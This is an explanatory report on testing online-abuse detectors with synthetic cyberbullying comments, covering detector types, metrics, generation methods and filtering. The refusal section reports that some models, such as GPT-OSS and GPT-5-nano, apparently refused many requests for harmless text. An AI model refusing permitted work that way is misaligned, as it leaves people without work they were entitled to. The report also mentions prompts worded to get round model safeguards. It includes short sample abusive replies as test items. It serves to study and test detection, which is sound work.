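# Testing online-abuse detection with synthetic cyberbullying comments

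## Cyberbullying, the systems that detect it, and why researchers write the abuse themselves

Cyberbullying is bullying by electronic means, such as comments under a post, group chats or direct messages. Large platforms receive far more comments than human moderators can read, so they leave much of the sorting to software. To test how well that software works, researchers can write a social media post with both abusive and harmless replies, then count which replies the software flags. The abusive replies are synthetic, meaning nobody sent them to a real victim, and language models now often write them.

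Most researchers define cyberbullying by intent, repetition and an imbalance of power. *A Large-Scale English Multi-Label Twitter Dataset for Online Abuse Detection* (Salawu, Lumsden and He, 2021) takes its definition from Smith and colleagues (2008), who describe an aggressive, intentional act that someone carries out repeatedly against a victim who cannot easily defend themselves. Online, the bully's advantage is more often numbers, popularity or a false name than physical size. "Online abuse" is a wider term that includes one-off insults, grooming and revenge porn as well as bullying.

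A single comment rarely shows any of the three marks of cyberbullying. "Nice shoes" may be a compliment, a joke between friends, or the fortieth such message this month from the same group of classmates. A test made of single replies therefore measures something broader than cyberbullying in the strict sense, and labelers must decide how to handle the intent and history that the text leaves out.

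### Harassment, trolling and flaming

Types of abusive comments overlap. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) lists flaming, harassment, denigration, impersonation, outing, boycott and cyberstalking as forms of cyberbullying, and treats trolling as a separate form of abuse. Harassment, trolling and flaming can all happen in comments, so they suit a test built from a post and its replies. For example, the parent post (the post being replied to) could be "Ran my first 5K today! 41 minutes and I didn't stop once."

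Harassment is hostile attention aimed at a particular person to humiliate them or wear them down. A mild example is "You again. Nobody here likes you and nobody wants to see you run." The comment insults the runner rather than the run, and "again" suggests a history between the two people.

Trolls post messages to get a reaction and need not believe what they write. A troll might comment, "41 minutes is a walk. Races should ban anyone this slow, change my mind." Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho use Bishop's 2013 definition of trolling, which covers messages "intended to be provocative, offensive, or menacing". They also summarise a 2018 study by de la Vega and Ng, in which the victim engaged with the troll in 26.9% of incidents.

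Flaming is an open outburst of insults, usually during an argument: "Oh shut UP, you idiot, you know NOTHING about running!!" This is the easiest of the three examples for software to catch because the words themselves are hostile. The trolling reply contains no insulting words, and a reader could take it for a blunt opinion about race rules.

### Four kinds of detector

A detector is any system that judges whether a text is abusive. The four kinds in use take different inputs, which matters a lot when the abuse lies in how a reply relates to its parent post.

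A trained classifier is a fairly small model that learns from comments people have already labelled. It gives a piece of text a score, normally between 0 and 1, for each category it covers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the rule from the examples, so changing the rule means training it again. It is fast, though, and takes little computing power to run. Detoxify is a common open example. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from Detoxify's developers that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. A friend's congratulations are therefore likely to be scored as toxic if they include swearing.

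A moderation service is a classifier that a company runs on its own servers. Users send text and get scores back, but cannot inspect or freeze the model. For most of the past decade the standard one was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores short texts for toxicity, insult, threat and a few other attributes. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. They also report that it scored each text in isolation, without the parent post, and used only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving versions numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known collection of test sentences, about 10,000 sentences moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

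Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not help with migration after that. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun published Perspective results, but Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is still running and free. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*, it takes text or images and returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. Two of the categories are harassment and threatening harassment. The definition of harassment is close to circular (content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target"), so a tester learns little from it about where the line falls. The newest version of the guide pairs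 the endpoint with OpenAI's GPT-6.2, but the moderation model itself dates from September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The company plans to keep upgrading it and warns that score cut-offs may need recalibration, which is a good reason to record the date of every test.

A guard model is a language model that its developers have tuned to moderate conversations with a chatbot. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that version 4 takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The default list has 14 categories, and general harassment or bullying is not among them. The hate category covers only attacks based on protected characteristics such as race, religion or disability, sexual harassment falls under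 sex crimes, and defamation means false claims about a real person. "Nobody here likes you and nobody wants to see you run" fits none of these categories, so "safe" is the right answer under the default list. Unless the tester rewrote the list, a finding that Llama Guard misses bullying mostly reflects what the list contains. Meta allows custom categories, but the result then depends on the tester's wording as well as on the model.

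Meta still offers Llama Guard 4, which its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page lists in the menu of current models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026) that Meta would close its hosted Llama API on 6 July 2026. That service ran models on Meta's machines, so anyone who has downloaded Llama Guard can keep using it.

The last kind is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, instructed to judge comments. It can take any input that fits in the prompt, including a written policy, the parent post and earlier replies, and return whatever the instructions request, such as a label, a score or a paragraph of reasons. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, fall between this kind and a guard model. They take a policy and a text and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens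 of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them, and that they are slow and costly to run on everything a platform publishes.

Cost is the usual objection to general models too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that use them only for sarcasm and other ambiguous cases, and leave most of the work to smaller models. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML applied abusive labels too rarely, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 applied them too often. All four models are well out of date, and current ones may err in a different direction, but a tester should expect some lean one way or the other. Small communities seem to be moving to general models despite the cost. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, a user who asked what could replace Perspective was told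 to use AI with automation rules.

### Why real abuse is hard to come by

Real cyberbullying messages, the obvious material for testing a detector, are hard to collect, largely because the people involved are often children. Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho note that cyberbullying happens mostly during the school years. Researchers would need consent from the victim and the victim's parents, and arguably from the bully, who is probably also a minor. Many of the messages are also in private chats. Sprugnoli and colleagues (2018) worked around these problems by collecting simulated bullying episodes on WhatsApp, so researchers were using made-up abuse before they had today's language models to write it.

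Better data makes privacy harder to protect. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a detector needs more personal data about the people involved if it takes account of who is speaking, to whom, and what passed between them. They published their archive of Perspective scores with record identifiers instead of the comment texts, so some of the original comments may no longer be retrievable. They add that platforms have been cutting back researchers' access to data since 2024.

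Abuse is rare even in public posts. In one early collection of 5,362 tweets, only 220 contained harassment, about 4%. To find more, Salawu and colleagues searched Twitter for posts likely to be abusive, using 15 common swear words and a set of hashtags. Of the 62,587 tweets they collected, 51,014 (about four-fifths) contained profanity, 3,254 were labelled "bullying", and 79 contained threats. Only 10 hurt someone by shutting them out of a group, which is common in bullying among teenagers. Ten examples are too few to estimate how well a detector catches exclusion. The collection also leans towards crude language, although the same researchers observe that some of the most potent abuse online contains no profanity.

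People then have to read all the messages. Salawu and colleagues recruited 17 annotators and had three of them label each tweet, or roughly 11,000 tweets per person. They wanted annotators close in age to the people sending and receiving the messages, but accepted only adults aged 18 to 35 to protect young people's welfare.

The data also goes out of date. Several older studies relied on data from Myspace, Formspring and similar sites that few people use any more. Kath and colleagues describe slang and coded hate speech changing faster than human moderators can label examples. The Salawu tweets are from late 2019, and some would probably sound dated to a fifteen-year-old.

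Writing the comments removes some of these obstacles. Researchers don't need a victim's consent, and they can put this month's slang into the replies or write a hundred examples of exclusion where Twitter yielded ten. They can also keep the parent post fixed and change only the reply, which collected data doesn't allow. For example, they might pair the trolling reply above with a harmless counterpart, a reply that resembles an abusive one in topic, length or wording but is not abusive: "41 minutes is a great start. Races should hand out cake to anyone this cheerful." If the detector flags both, it is probably reacting to the shape of the sentence. People still have to check the synthetic comments, and made-up abuse is also unpleasant to read.

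### Training a detector and testing one

Researchers and companies use synthetic abuse in two different ways. One is training, where developers add it to the examples from which a detector learns. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 produce 274,000 toxic and benign statements about different demographic groups, and classifiers improved after training on them. For an earlier version of its moderation model, OpenAI generated template sentences that call a group of people, or an object such as a blanket, selfish or foolish. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 of these raised the model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

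This report covers testing, which uses synthetic comments to measure how well a detector works without changing it. Poor synthetic examples are harder to catch in testing than in training. A developer who trains on poor examples can still discover the mistake by testing on good ones, but poor test examples directly affect the published result. A detector tested on comments it was trained on will also look better than it is.

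### Recall, false positives, precision and F1

Suppose a test set has 200 replies, 100 abusive and 100 harmless, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Recall is the share of abusive comments that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 10 of 100, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 80 of 90, or about 0.89. Half the comments in this set are abusive, and the same detector would have lower precision on a platform where abuse is rarer.

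Recall means little by itself. A detector that flags every reply scores a perfect 1.00, with a false positive rate of 1.00 to match. F1 guards against this by combining precision and recall in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the counts above, F1 is about 0.84. As the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two. If the detector flagged only one reply, and that reply was abusive, precision would be 1.00 and recall 0.01. Their ordinary average would be 0.51, but F1 would be 0.02. F1 ignores the 90 harmless replies that the detector correctly left alone, so testers who care about wrongly flagged users also report the false positive rate.

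When a detector outputs a score, all four numbers depend on the threshold above which it flags a comment. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless replies. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Gervais and colleagues (2025) tried every threshold for Perspective on tweets from the US Congress, using human judgments of political incivility as the standard, and F1 never rose above 0.33. Some of that shortfall is probably because Jigsaw built Perspective to score toxicity, which is not quite the same as incivility.

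## Building the posts and the replies

To build a set of synthetic comments, a tester chooses the kinds of abuse to cover, finds or invents parent posts, writes abusive replies and harmless counterparts, and then removes flawed or repetitive replies. Researchers have focused mostly on the abusive replies, but carelessly made harmless ones can make a weak detector look good.

### Choosing what to test

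A tester starts with a list of the behaviours to cover and decides how many comments to write for each.

The best-known way of drawing up such a list comes from software engineering. In functional testing, an engineer gives a program inputs that each test one behaviour and checks the outputs against the right answers, without looking at the code. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, applied this method to hate speech detectors. They took 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it, so the team added that behaviour to the list.

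Röttger and colleagues then cut the list to 29 behaviours, dropping any that needed a surrounding conversation, an image or a language other than English, and any whose correct label was open to real dispute. Eighteen of the 29 are forms of hate, such as a direct threat, hate phrased as a question, or a hateful sentence with letters missing. The other 11 are harmless but resemble hate, including swearing at nobody in particular, slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, and abuse of objects such as cauliflower. They made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example by turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants".

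The cases are short, about nine words on average. Röttger and colleagues wrote some of them individually, but 3,495 of the original 3,901 came from 460 templates with a gap for a slur or the name of a group. The templates produce the same sentences about seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. After human annotators checked the cases, 3,728 remained. Testers who run a detector on them get 29 separate results, and might learn, for example, that it handles threats well but flags people who say that nobody deserves to die.

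HateCheck's results are no longer current, because the detectors that Röttger and colleagues tested are long out of date. Its design is still useful, but a cyberbullying tester cannot reuse its labels. HateCheck counts only abuse of protected groups as hate, so it labels "You make me sick", said to one person, as "non-hate". A bullying test would count that reply as abusive. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because they found no agreement on when a joke is hateful. A lot of bullying takes the form of jokes at someone's expense, so a cyberbullying test has to include humour, even though people will disagree about some of the labels.

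Sentences from templates also don't look much like real comments. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, kept HateCheck's behaviours, except the five about odd spellings, and had GPT-3.5 write the cases. They requested 40 messages for each combination of group and behaviour. They measured repetition with self-BLEU, which compares the word sequences in each text with those in all the others. A lower score means less repetition. For sequences of up to four words, HateCheck scored 0.761 and the new set 0.594. GPT-3.5 also added themes that the templates lacked, because people attack different groups over different things. This work is dated too, since OpenAI had already scheduled that version of GPT-3.5 for retirement in June 2024.

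### Finding something to reply to

HateCheck's cases stand alone, whereas a test of replies needs parent posts. The tester can take them from real threads or make them up.

Real threads offer a variety that is hard to invent. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) took its threads from Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit, and covered many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Each thread came with the subreddit's name, the title, the opening post and the comments. In one, someone asks why Korean pop stars all have such similar Instagram usernames, a question few testers would have thought of.

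A test set built from real threads attaches abuse to real people's words. Lee and colleagues replaced the Reddit usernames with codes, but someone could still identify a writer by searching for a distinctive sentence. Old public threads may also already be in a detector's training data.

Invented posts avoid these problems and let the tester control the topic, the length and how much the writer reveals. They are probably blander than real posts, especially if a language model writes them in one session. A tester can compromise by keeping the topic and rough length of a real post and changing every other detail.

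The kind of post also affects the abuse that people write under it. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2020), in *A Multimodal Dataset of Images and Text to Study Abusive Language*, collected Italian comments on more than 1,000 images from teenagers, who wrote them in class during a simulated scenario. The types of comment varied with whether a picture showed people, and with the gender of those people. Menini and colleagues also found that comments under images differ from WhatsApp messages. A test built entirely on text posts about hobbies may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a photo-sharing site.

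Whatever the source, each parent post needs both abusive and harmless replies. If all the abuse appears under posts about weight and all the harmless replies are under posts about baking, a detector can predict the label from the topic alone.

### Generating replies from assigned roles

One way to get abusive replies is to give a language model a cast of characters and a quarrel, and have it write the whole conversation. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025), in *SynBullying*, used eleven fictional teenagers: one victim, two bullies, four friends of the victim and four friends of the bullies. Each conversation starts from one of four situations:

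- A shy boy invites his class to watch him dance in a ballet.
- A pupil tells a teacher that classmates brought cigarettes to school, and the classmates face suspension.
- A hard-working pupil's mother persuades the teachers to give everyone more homework.
- Classmates find an online video of a shy pupil dancing badly.

All four come from the WhatsApp role-play that Sprugnoli and colleagues ran, so the synthetic and acted conversations have the same starting points.

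Kazemi and colleagues collected 40 conversations from each of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2. They asked for at least 100 messages per conversation. GPT-4o averaged 119, Grok-2 averaged 99 and Llama 3.3 about 83. The full set has 12,030 messages but covers only four incidents.

Because one model writes all eleven parts in one go, later messages can respond to earlier ones. A friend of the bullies can join in after the first insult, and a nickname from early in the conversation can reappear fifty messages later. A set of single replies can't show this kind of pile-on.

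The roles also give each message a rough label. A bully's message is more likely to be abusive than a defender's, but bullies sometimes write harmless things and victims sometimes insult people back. Kazemi and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a judge model to read each finished conversation and mark every message as harmful or harmless. It marked 35% of the messages generated by GPT-4o as harmful, 39% of those generated by Llama and 54% of those generated by Grok.

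The harmless messages therefore come from the same conversations as the abusive ones and share their topic and style. But few are likely to be close counterparts of the abusive messages. For example, "Leave him alone" has little in common with the insult it answers. A tester who wants to test detectors on single comments also has to keep the context. GPT-4o had the whole conversation as input when it labelled message 40, so a detector given only that message has a harder task. A follow-up paper, *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), found that the generators roughly reproduce how much each participant talks but distort humour and self-defence.

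### Generating replies from personas

Lee and colleagues generated single replies, which is closer to what happens under a social media post. They describe each imaginary commenter in two parts, one for the person and one for what that person is trying to do in the thread. GPT-4o writes the description of the person:

a_in = M_in(t_h, u, s_top, s_recent)

Here M_in is GPT-4o, t_h is a Reddit thread that serves as a seed, u is the type of user (newcomer, regular or long-time), s_top is where the user is most active on Reddit, and s_recent is where they have been active recently. The result, a_in, is a profile with a username, a short biography, interests, areas of knowledge and a usual comment length. One newcomer profile describes a 29-year-old graphic designer in Portland who plays hockey and gardens indoors. Lee and colleagues drew the subreddits at random from a list of 30,472 and made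 1,000 profiles for each type of user.

The other part describes the commenter's strategy:

a_ex = (h, d, e)

The letter h stands for the strategy's name, d for a description of its intent, and e for a set of example comments. Lee and colleagues took six trolling strategies from one of their earlier datasets: aggression, shocking, endangering, antipathy, hypocriticism and digression. "Shocking", for instance, means raising a sensitive subject to get an emotional reaction. In a separate version of the experiment, they replaced the six strategies with four categories of more open abuse, such as profanity and hate speech.

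They then pair a profile with a strategy at random and give both to a generator, M, which becomes a "harmful agent", A_H:

A_H ← M(a_in, a_ex)

The agent reads a thread, x, and writes one comment in reply to the last comment there:

h = A_H(x)

This last h is the finished comment and has nothing to do with the h that names a strategy.

Two replies to the thread about Korean pop stars' usernames show how the profile and the strategy affect what the generator writes. Given the profile of a toy collector and the antipathy strategy, it compared the usernames to the stars' plastic surgery. Given the profile of a military history enthusiast and the shocking strategy, it compared them to the names of North Korean hackers, which clearly reflects the military profile.

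Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 comments with each of three models: Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek model of the same size, and GPT-4o. They also had each model write comments from the thread alone, without a persona, and compared how varied the results were:

| Generator | Persona | Self-BLEU | Type-token ratio | Distinct words | Entropy of trolling types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 3.877 | 0.039 | 4,044 | 2.251 |
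| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 1.699 | 0.051 | 6,776 | 2.699 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | No | 1.750 | 0.065 | 4,394 | 2.596 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | Yes | 1.208 | 0.076 | 6,890 | 2.765 |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.259 | 0.078 | 4,707 | 2.485 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.522 | 0.066 | 6,902 | 2.766 |

Self-BLEU is on a different scale here from the one Jin and colleagues used, but lower still means less repetition. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. For the last column, GPT-4o sorted the comments into ten types of trolling, such as belittling, nitpicking and spreading rumours. Entropy is higher when the comments are spread more evenly over the types, up to about 3.3 when all ten are equally common.

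Personas helped on nearly every measure. Lee and colleagues write that the type-token ratio went up for every generator, but in their figures it fell for GPT-4o, probably because the comments got longer. Dividing the number of distinct words by the ratio gives the total length, which for GPT-4o rose from about 60,000 words to about 105,000. Longer texts repeat common words more often, so the ratio tends to fall. They also contain more distinct words, so some of GPT-4o's larger vocabulary comes from the extra length. The Llama and DeepSeek comments also got longer, but their ratios rose, which is better evidence that personas added variety.

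In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 comments for each of three threads and compared the comments' embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Without a persona, the comments on each thread clustered tightly, so a tester who asks for a hundred trolling replies to one post will mostly get variations on a few. Adding either the profile or the strategy spread the comments out.

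The synthetic comments also compare fairly well with collections that people wrote or gathered. They covered a larger area than any of eight older datasets on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. However, such maps distort distances, and two of the older datasets had a slightly higher average distance between comments.

The method uses a fixed list of strategies, so a new style of trolling will not appear until someone adds it. Lee and colleagues point out that generators with safety training tend to avoid openly aggressive language, and they were looking for comments that are hard to detect anyway. Their trolling set is therefore a poor test of whether a detector catches plain insults.

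### Having people act the parts

People can also write the comments through role-play. Sprugnoli and colleagues had Italian children act out four situations in a WhatsApp group, playing the victim, a bully or a supporter of one side. This produced ten conversations and 2,192 messages, which other researchers have since translated into English. A French project used the same approach and produced 2,912 messages.

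In *BullyBench*, Verma, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) worry that this kind of role-play can upset the children taking part or make bullying seem normal to them. They worked with twelve Irish teenagers, six boys and six girls aged 15 and 16, who never had to bully each other, even in play. Each teenager came in separately for a five-day placement and received written descriptions of bullying incidents. The teenager matched each incident to a platform, such as TikTok or Discord, and wrote replies that a bystander might post, some making things worse and some defending the victim. The next teenager wrote at least six messages before seeing the earlier ones, and could then reorder the whole collection. A psychologist was on call, and the teenagers could skip any task.

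The final set has 553 messages about ten incidents. The messages include spellings that teenagers use to get past filters, such as "unalived" for killed and "f@" for fat. The procedure was slow, running from late 2023 to mid-2025.

The bystander's point of view also skews the set. About 44% of the messages come from defenders of the victim, 34% from people who encourage the bully, 18% from bullies, and under 5% (about 25 messages) from victims. Verma and colleagues accept that this makes the set less true to life, since it leaves out direct confrontation. The skew may matter less for a test of comments under a post, because many people who reply to public posts are bystanders. The set is still too small to show much about any one kind of abuse.

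### Writing the harmless counterparts

Suppose a tester combines 500 abusive replies from Grok-2 with 500 ordinary messages written by teenagers. In the data that Kazemi and colleagues compared, Grok's messages averaged 16.5 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and the teenagers' messages 8.3. A rule that flagged everything longer than twelve tokens would probably do quite well on this set, even though it checks only length.

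How much this distorts a score depends on the detector. One trained or tuned on part of the set can learn to tell the two sources apart instead of detecting abuse. Other detectors can't do that, but they may still react to swearing, capital letters or a formal tone, so if all the harmless replies are polite, their scores partly measure politeness.

The same generator or the same people should therefore write both the abusive and the harmless replies, under the same parent posts and with the same instructions about length and style. Any later editing has to cover both too. If someone corrects spelling only in the harmless replies, a detector could use spelling mistakes to pick out the abusive ones.

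In *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation* (Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote social media posts in which one of 19 personas agreed or disagreed with one of 600 hateful statements. Each persona had an age, a job, a religion, a nationality and other traits. The agreeing posts are the hateful examples and the disagreeing posts are the harmless ones, and both have the same topic, imaginary author and format. Their tone can still differ. One disagreeing post opens by telling the other person how sorry the writer is to hear such a negative view, and a detector could classify it correctly from its polite tone alone.

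Lee and colleagues also used one process to generate both abusive and harmless comments. They instructed some agents to be helpful and non-toxic, but used the resulting comments only in a check where human readers judged 100 comments, half of them harmless. They ran the detectors only on abusive comments, so they could measure recall but not the false positive rate. Helpful comments are also easy to tell apart from trolling ones, and the majority verdict of five readers was right 96% of the time. Real moderators probably have more trouble with replies that look rude but aren't.

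HateCheck's method of changing as little as possible is the strictest, and it also works for replies. For example, the parent post could be "Baked bread again today. It came out flat but I'm still proud of it."

| | Abusive reply | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment / friendly teasing | You again. Every week you post a sad loaf and every week we all laugh at you. | You again. Every week you bake a flatter loaf and every week I eat half of it. |
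| Trolling / blunt criticism | Flat bread is what happens when people who can't cook refuse to buy it. Prove me wrong. | Flat bread is what happens when people who can't wait refuse to let it rise. Start again. |
| Flaming / quoting an insult to condemn it | What is WRONG with you, you absolute clown, STOP posting this garbage bread!! | Calling someone an "absolute clown" over a loaf is WRONG, so STOP it!! |

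The replies in each pair have the same number of words, and the tester has kept the capitals and punctuation as close as possible.

The harassment pair tests whether the detector can tell ridicule from affection. Both replies make fun of the bread and refer to a history ("every week"). In the abusive reply a whole group is laughing at the baker, while the other comes from somebody who eats half the loaf and is presumably a friend. A detector that flags both is probably reacting to the mockery, and would wrongly flag friends who tease each other.

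Neither reply in the trolling pair contains swearing or name-calling. The abusive reply is a jab at the baker followed by a dare to respond, while the blunt one is rude but explains what went wrong with the bread. The difference is small enough that some people will think the blunt reply is abusive too, so having several human labellers matters more for this pair than for the others. The pair is also worth testing with and without the parent post, because the trolling reply alone could pass for a grumpy opinion about home baking in general, but under the post it is aimed at somebody who has just said they are proud.

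The flaming pair tests whether the detector accounts for who is insulting whom. Both replies shout and contain "absolute clown", but one attacks the baker and the other defends the baker from somebody else's insult. A detector that flags both makes the mistake that Röttger and colleagues heard about in their interviews. On a real platform, that mistake means people who stand up for a victim get flagged along with the bully.

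Three pairs under one post are weak evidence, so a tester needs to repeat the pattern under many posts. Before going further, the tester can also check the set for accidental clues by sorting all the replies by length alone and seeing how well a cut-off separates the two halves. The same check works for exclamation marks, capital letters and swear words. If any of these features separates the halves much better than chance, the tester needs to rewrite the replies, unless the difference is deliberate, as it might be with swear words in a set about flaming.

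### Filtering out the failures

Generators do not always write what the tester asked for. Some outputs are not comments, such as a refusal or a note to the user. If a refusal stays in the abusive half of the set, a detector that correctly ignores it is counted as missing an abusive comment. Other outputs are comments of the wrong kind. Two judge models found that about 97% of the persona-based comments in Lee and colleagues' trolling set were harmful. If the judges were right and the rest stayed in the set labeled as abusive, even a perfect detector would score about 97% recall.

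Jin and colleagues automated this step with a second model, trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. For each behaviour, they wrote a few statements that had to be true of a suitable message. One behaviour is harmless text that negates something hateful, as in "No immigrant deserves to die." The model first checks whether the text contains a negation. A program then deletes the negating words, and the model checks whether the remaining text is hate speech against the group. The message is kept only if it passes both checks.

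The filter removed about a fifth of the messages, reducing them from 5,874 to 4,731. A human expert then reviewed a sample and judged that 83% of the whole sample showed the intended behaviour, compared with 89% of the messages that passed the filter.

The filter also removed some kinds of message much more often than others. Harmless words that look or sound like slurs, neutral statements about a group, and harmless negations were among those it removed most often. GPT-3.5 was often at fault. When Jin and colleagues asked for innocent uses of words that resemble slurs for Muslims, one result was a kind remark about the call to prayer that contained no such word. But the filter also made mistakes. It rejected one hateful sentence for supposedly having only one clause, although the sentence had a relative clause. Jin and colleagues conclude that people may have to write the cases themselves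 for the kinds of message where most of the generated ones are bad.

The choice of filter can also bias the result. If the tester filters with the detector under test, or with a closely related model, the filter removes the abuse that the detector misses, which inflates the detector's score. This is a good reason to use an unrelated model and to have a person read samples of both the rejected and the accepted replies. The harmless half should go through the same filter.

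### Removing near-duplicates

The last step is to find replies that say the same thing. If 20 of the 100 abusive replies are versions of one sentence, a detector that misses that sentence loses up to 20 points of recall for one mistake.

Verma and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write a companion set to BullyBench. They combined 15 bullying incidents with 10 ways in which each might spread online, and got 134 usable conversations out of 150 attempts. To check for repetition, they measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of messages, which is 1 for texts that the embedding treats as identical and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.2 and 0.4, which they took as a sign of variety, but two of the 15 incidents each had more than 15 exact duplicates. An average over thousands of pairs can be low even when a small cluster of messages are copies, so it is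 better to find the closest match for each reply and read the closest pairs.

A sensible order is to remove replies that are identical apart from capitals, punctuation and emoji, and then use embeddings to find paraphrases. No single similarity score separates duplicates from distinct replies, and short comments on the same post will always look somewhat alike. The tester has to read some pairs and choose a cut-off for each set of replies.

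Harmless counterparts complicate the check for near-duplicates because they are written to closely resemble abusive replies. A program that compares all the replies together would flag the two about the flat loaf and delete one. The check should therefore run separately on the abusive and harmless replies, and deleting a reply should also delete its counterpart. Röttger and colleagues followed a similar rule in HateCheck. Only 22 cases had unclear labels, but they removed all 173 cases from the same templates so that no group ended up with fewer sentences than the others.

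## How generated abuse differs from human abuse

Filtering and removing duplicates get rid of individual bad replies, but they don't help when nearly all of a generator's replies are wrong in the same direction. Language models tend to either refuse to write abuse or write something milder or cruder than a human bully would. Which of these happens depends mainly on the model. Kath and colleagues also describe generated abuse as reflecting each model's safety constraints and biases, including a tendency to avoid some categories of harm entirely. Most of the measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

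### Refusal

In 2025 Shen and colleagues published HateBench, a collection of hateful and harmless texts about identity groups that six language models had written. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the exercise with the same six models and three more. Each model made 1,836 attempts. Half of the prompts asked for negative text about a group, and half for neutral or positive text. Two-thirds of the attempts used wording meant to get round the model's safeguards. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge model, then sorted the 16,524 outputs:

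| Generator | Hateful | Harmless | Refused or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |
| Vicuna | 874 | 761 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 873 | 852 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 857 | 971 | 8 |
| OPT | 742 | 1,070 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| Total | 5,054 | 5,899 | 5,571 |

A third of the outputs were unusable, and the true share is probably a little higher. When Becker and colleagues checked 900 outputs by hand, they found 33 refusals that the judge model had labelled harmless.

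GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano seem to have refused many harmless requests as well. Each received 918 requests for neutral or positive text but produced only about 315 harmless outputs, which is close to the 306 of those requests that were worded plainly. The models probably refused anything that looked like an attempt to get round their safeguards, whatever it asked for. Mistral-Instruct, by contrast, received 918 requests for negative text and produced 1,253 hateful outputs. If the judge's labels are right, at least 335 of those outputs came from requests for neutral or positive text. A tester who labelled each output by what the prompt had asked for would mislabel them.

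Refusals also change over time. Shen and colleagues got 312 hateful texts from GPT-4 and 1,079 from GPT-3.5, while the reproduction yielded none from GPT-4 and 455 from GPT-3.5. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to fixes in the models' safeguards. A tester who follows a published method a year later may get a very different test set.

The finished set reflects the style of the models that comply. Two-thirds of the hateful texts in the reproduction come from Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, four small open models from the original study, and another quarter come from Mistral-Instruct. Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes wrote incoherent text. Dolly2's outputs were also long, averaging 182 words against 49 for GPT-3.5. A good score on this set mostly shows that a detector recognises hate written by small open models.

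GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano wrote more than a fifth of the harmless half (1,330 texts) but none of the hateful half. A detector could therefore learn to recognise a generator's style instead of abuse. The simplest fix is to keep equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each generator, which means dropping any generator that supplies only one kind.

Larger collections have the same problem. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 155,380 prompts, each combining a persona with one of 34 identity groups. Claude 3 Haiku returned usable text for 12.3% of them and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%. A panel of judge models labelled between 3.6% (GPT-4o-mini) and 18.7% (Llama) of each model's usable texts hateful. Because of both differences, Llama supplied roughly 28,800 of the 109,788 hateful texts and Claude about 800. The three commercial models together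 supplied about 5%.

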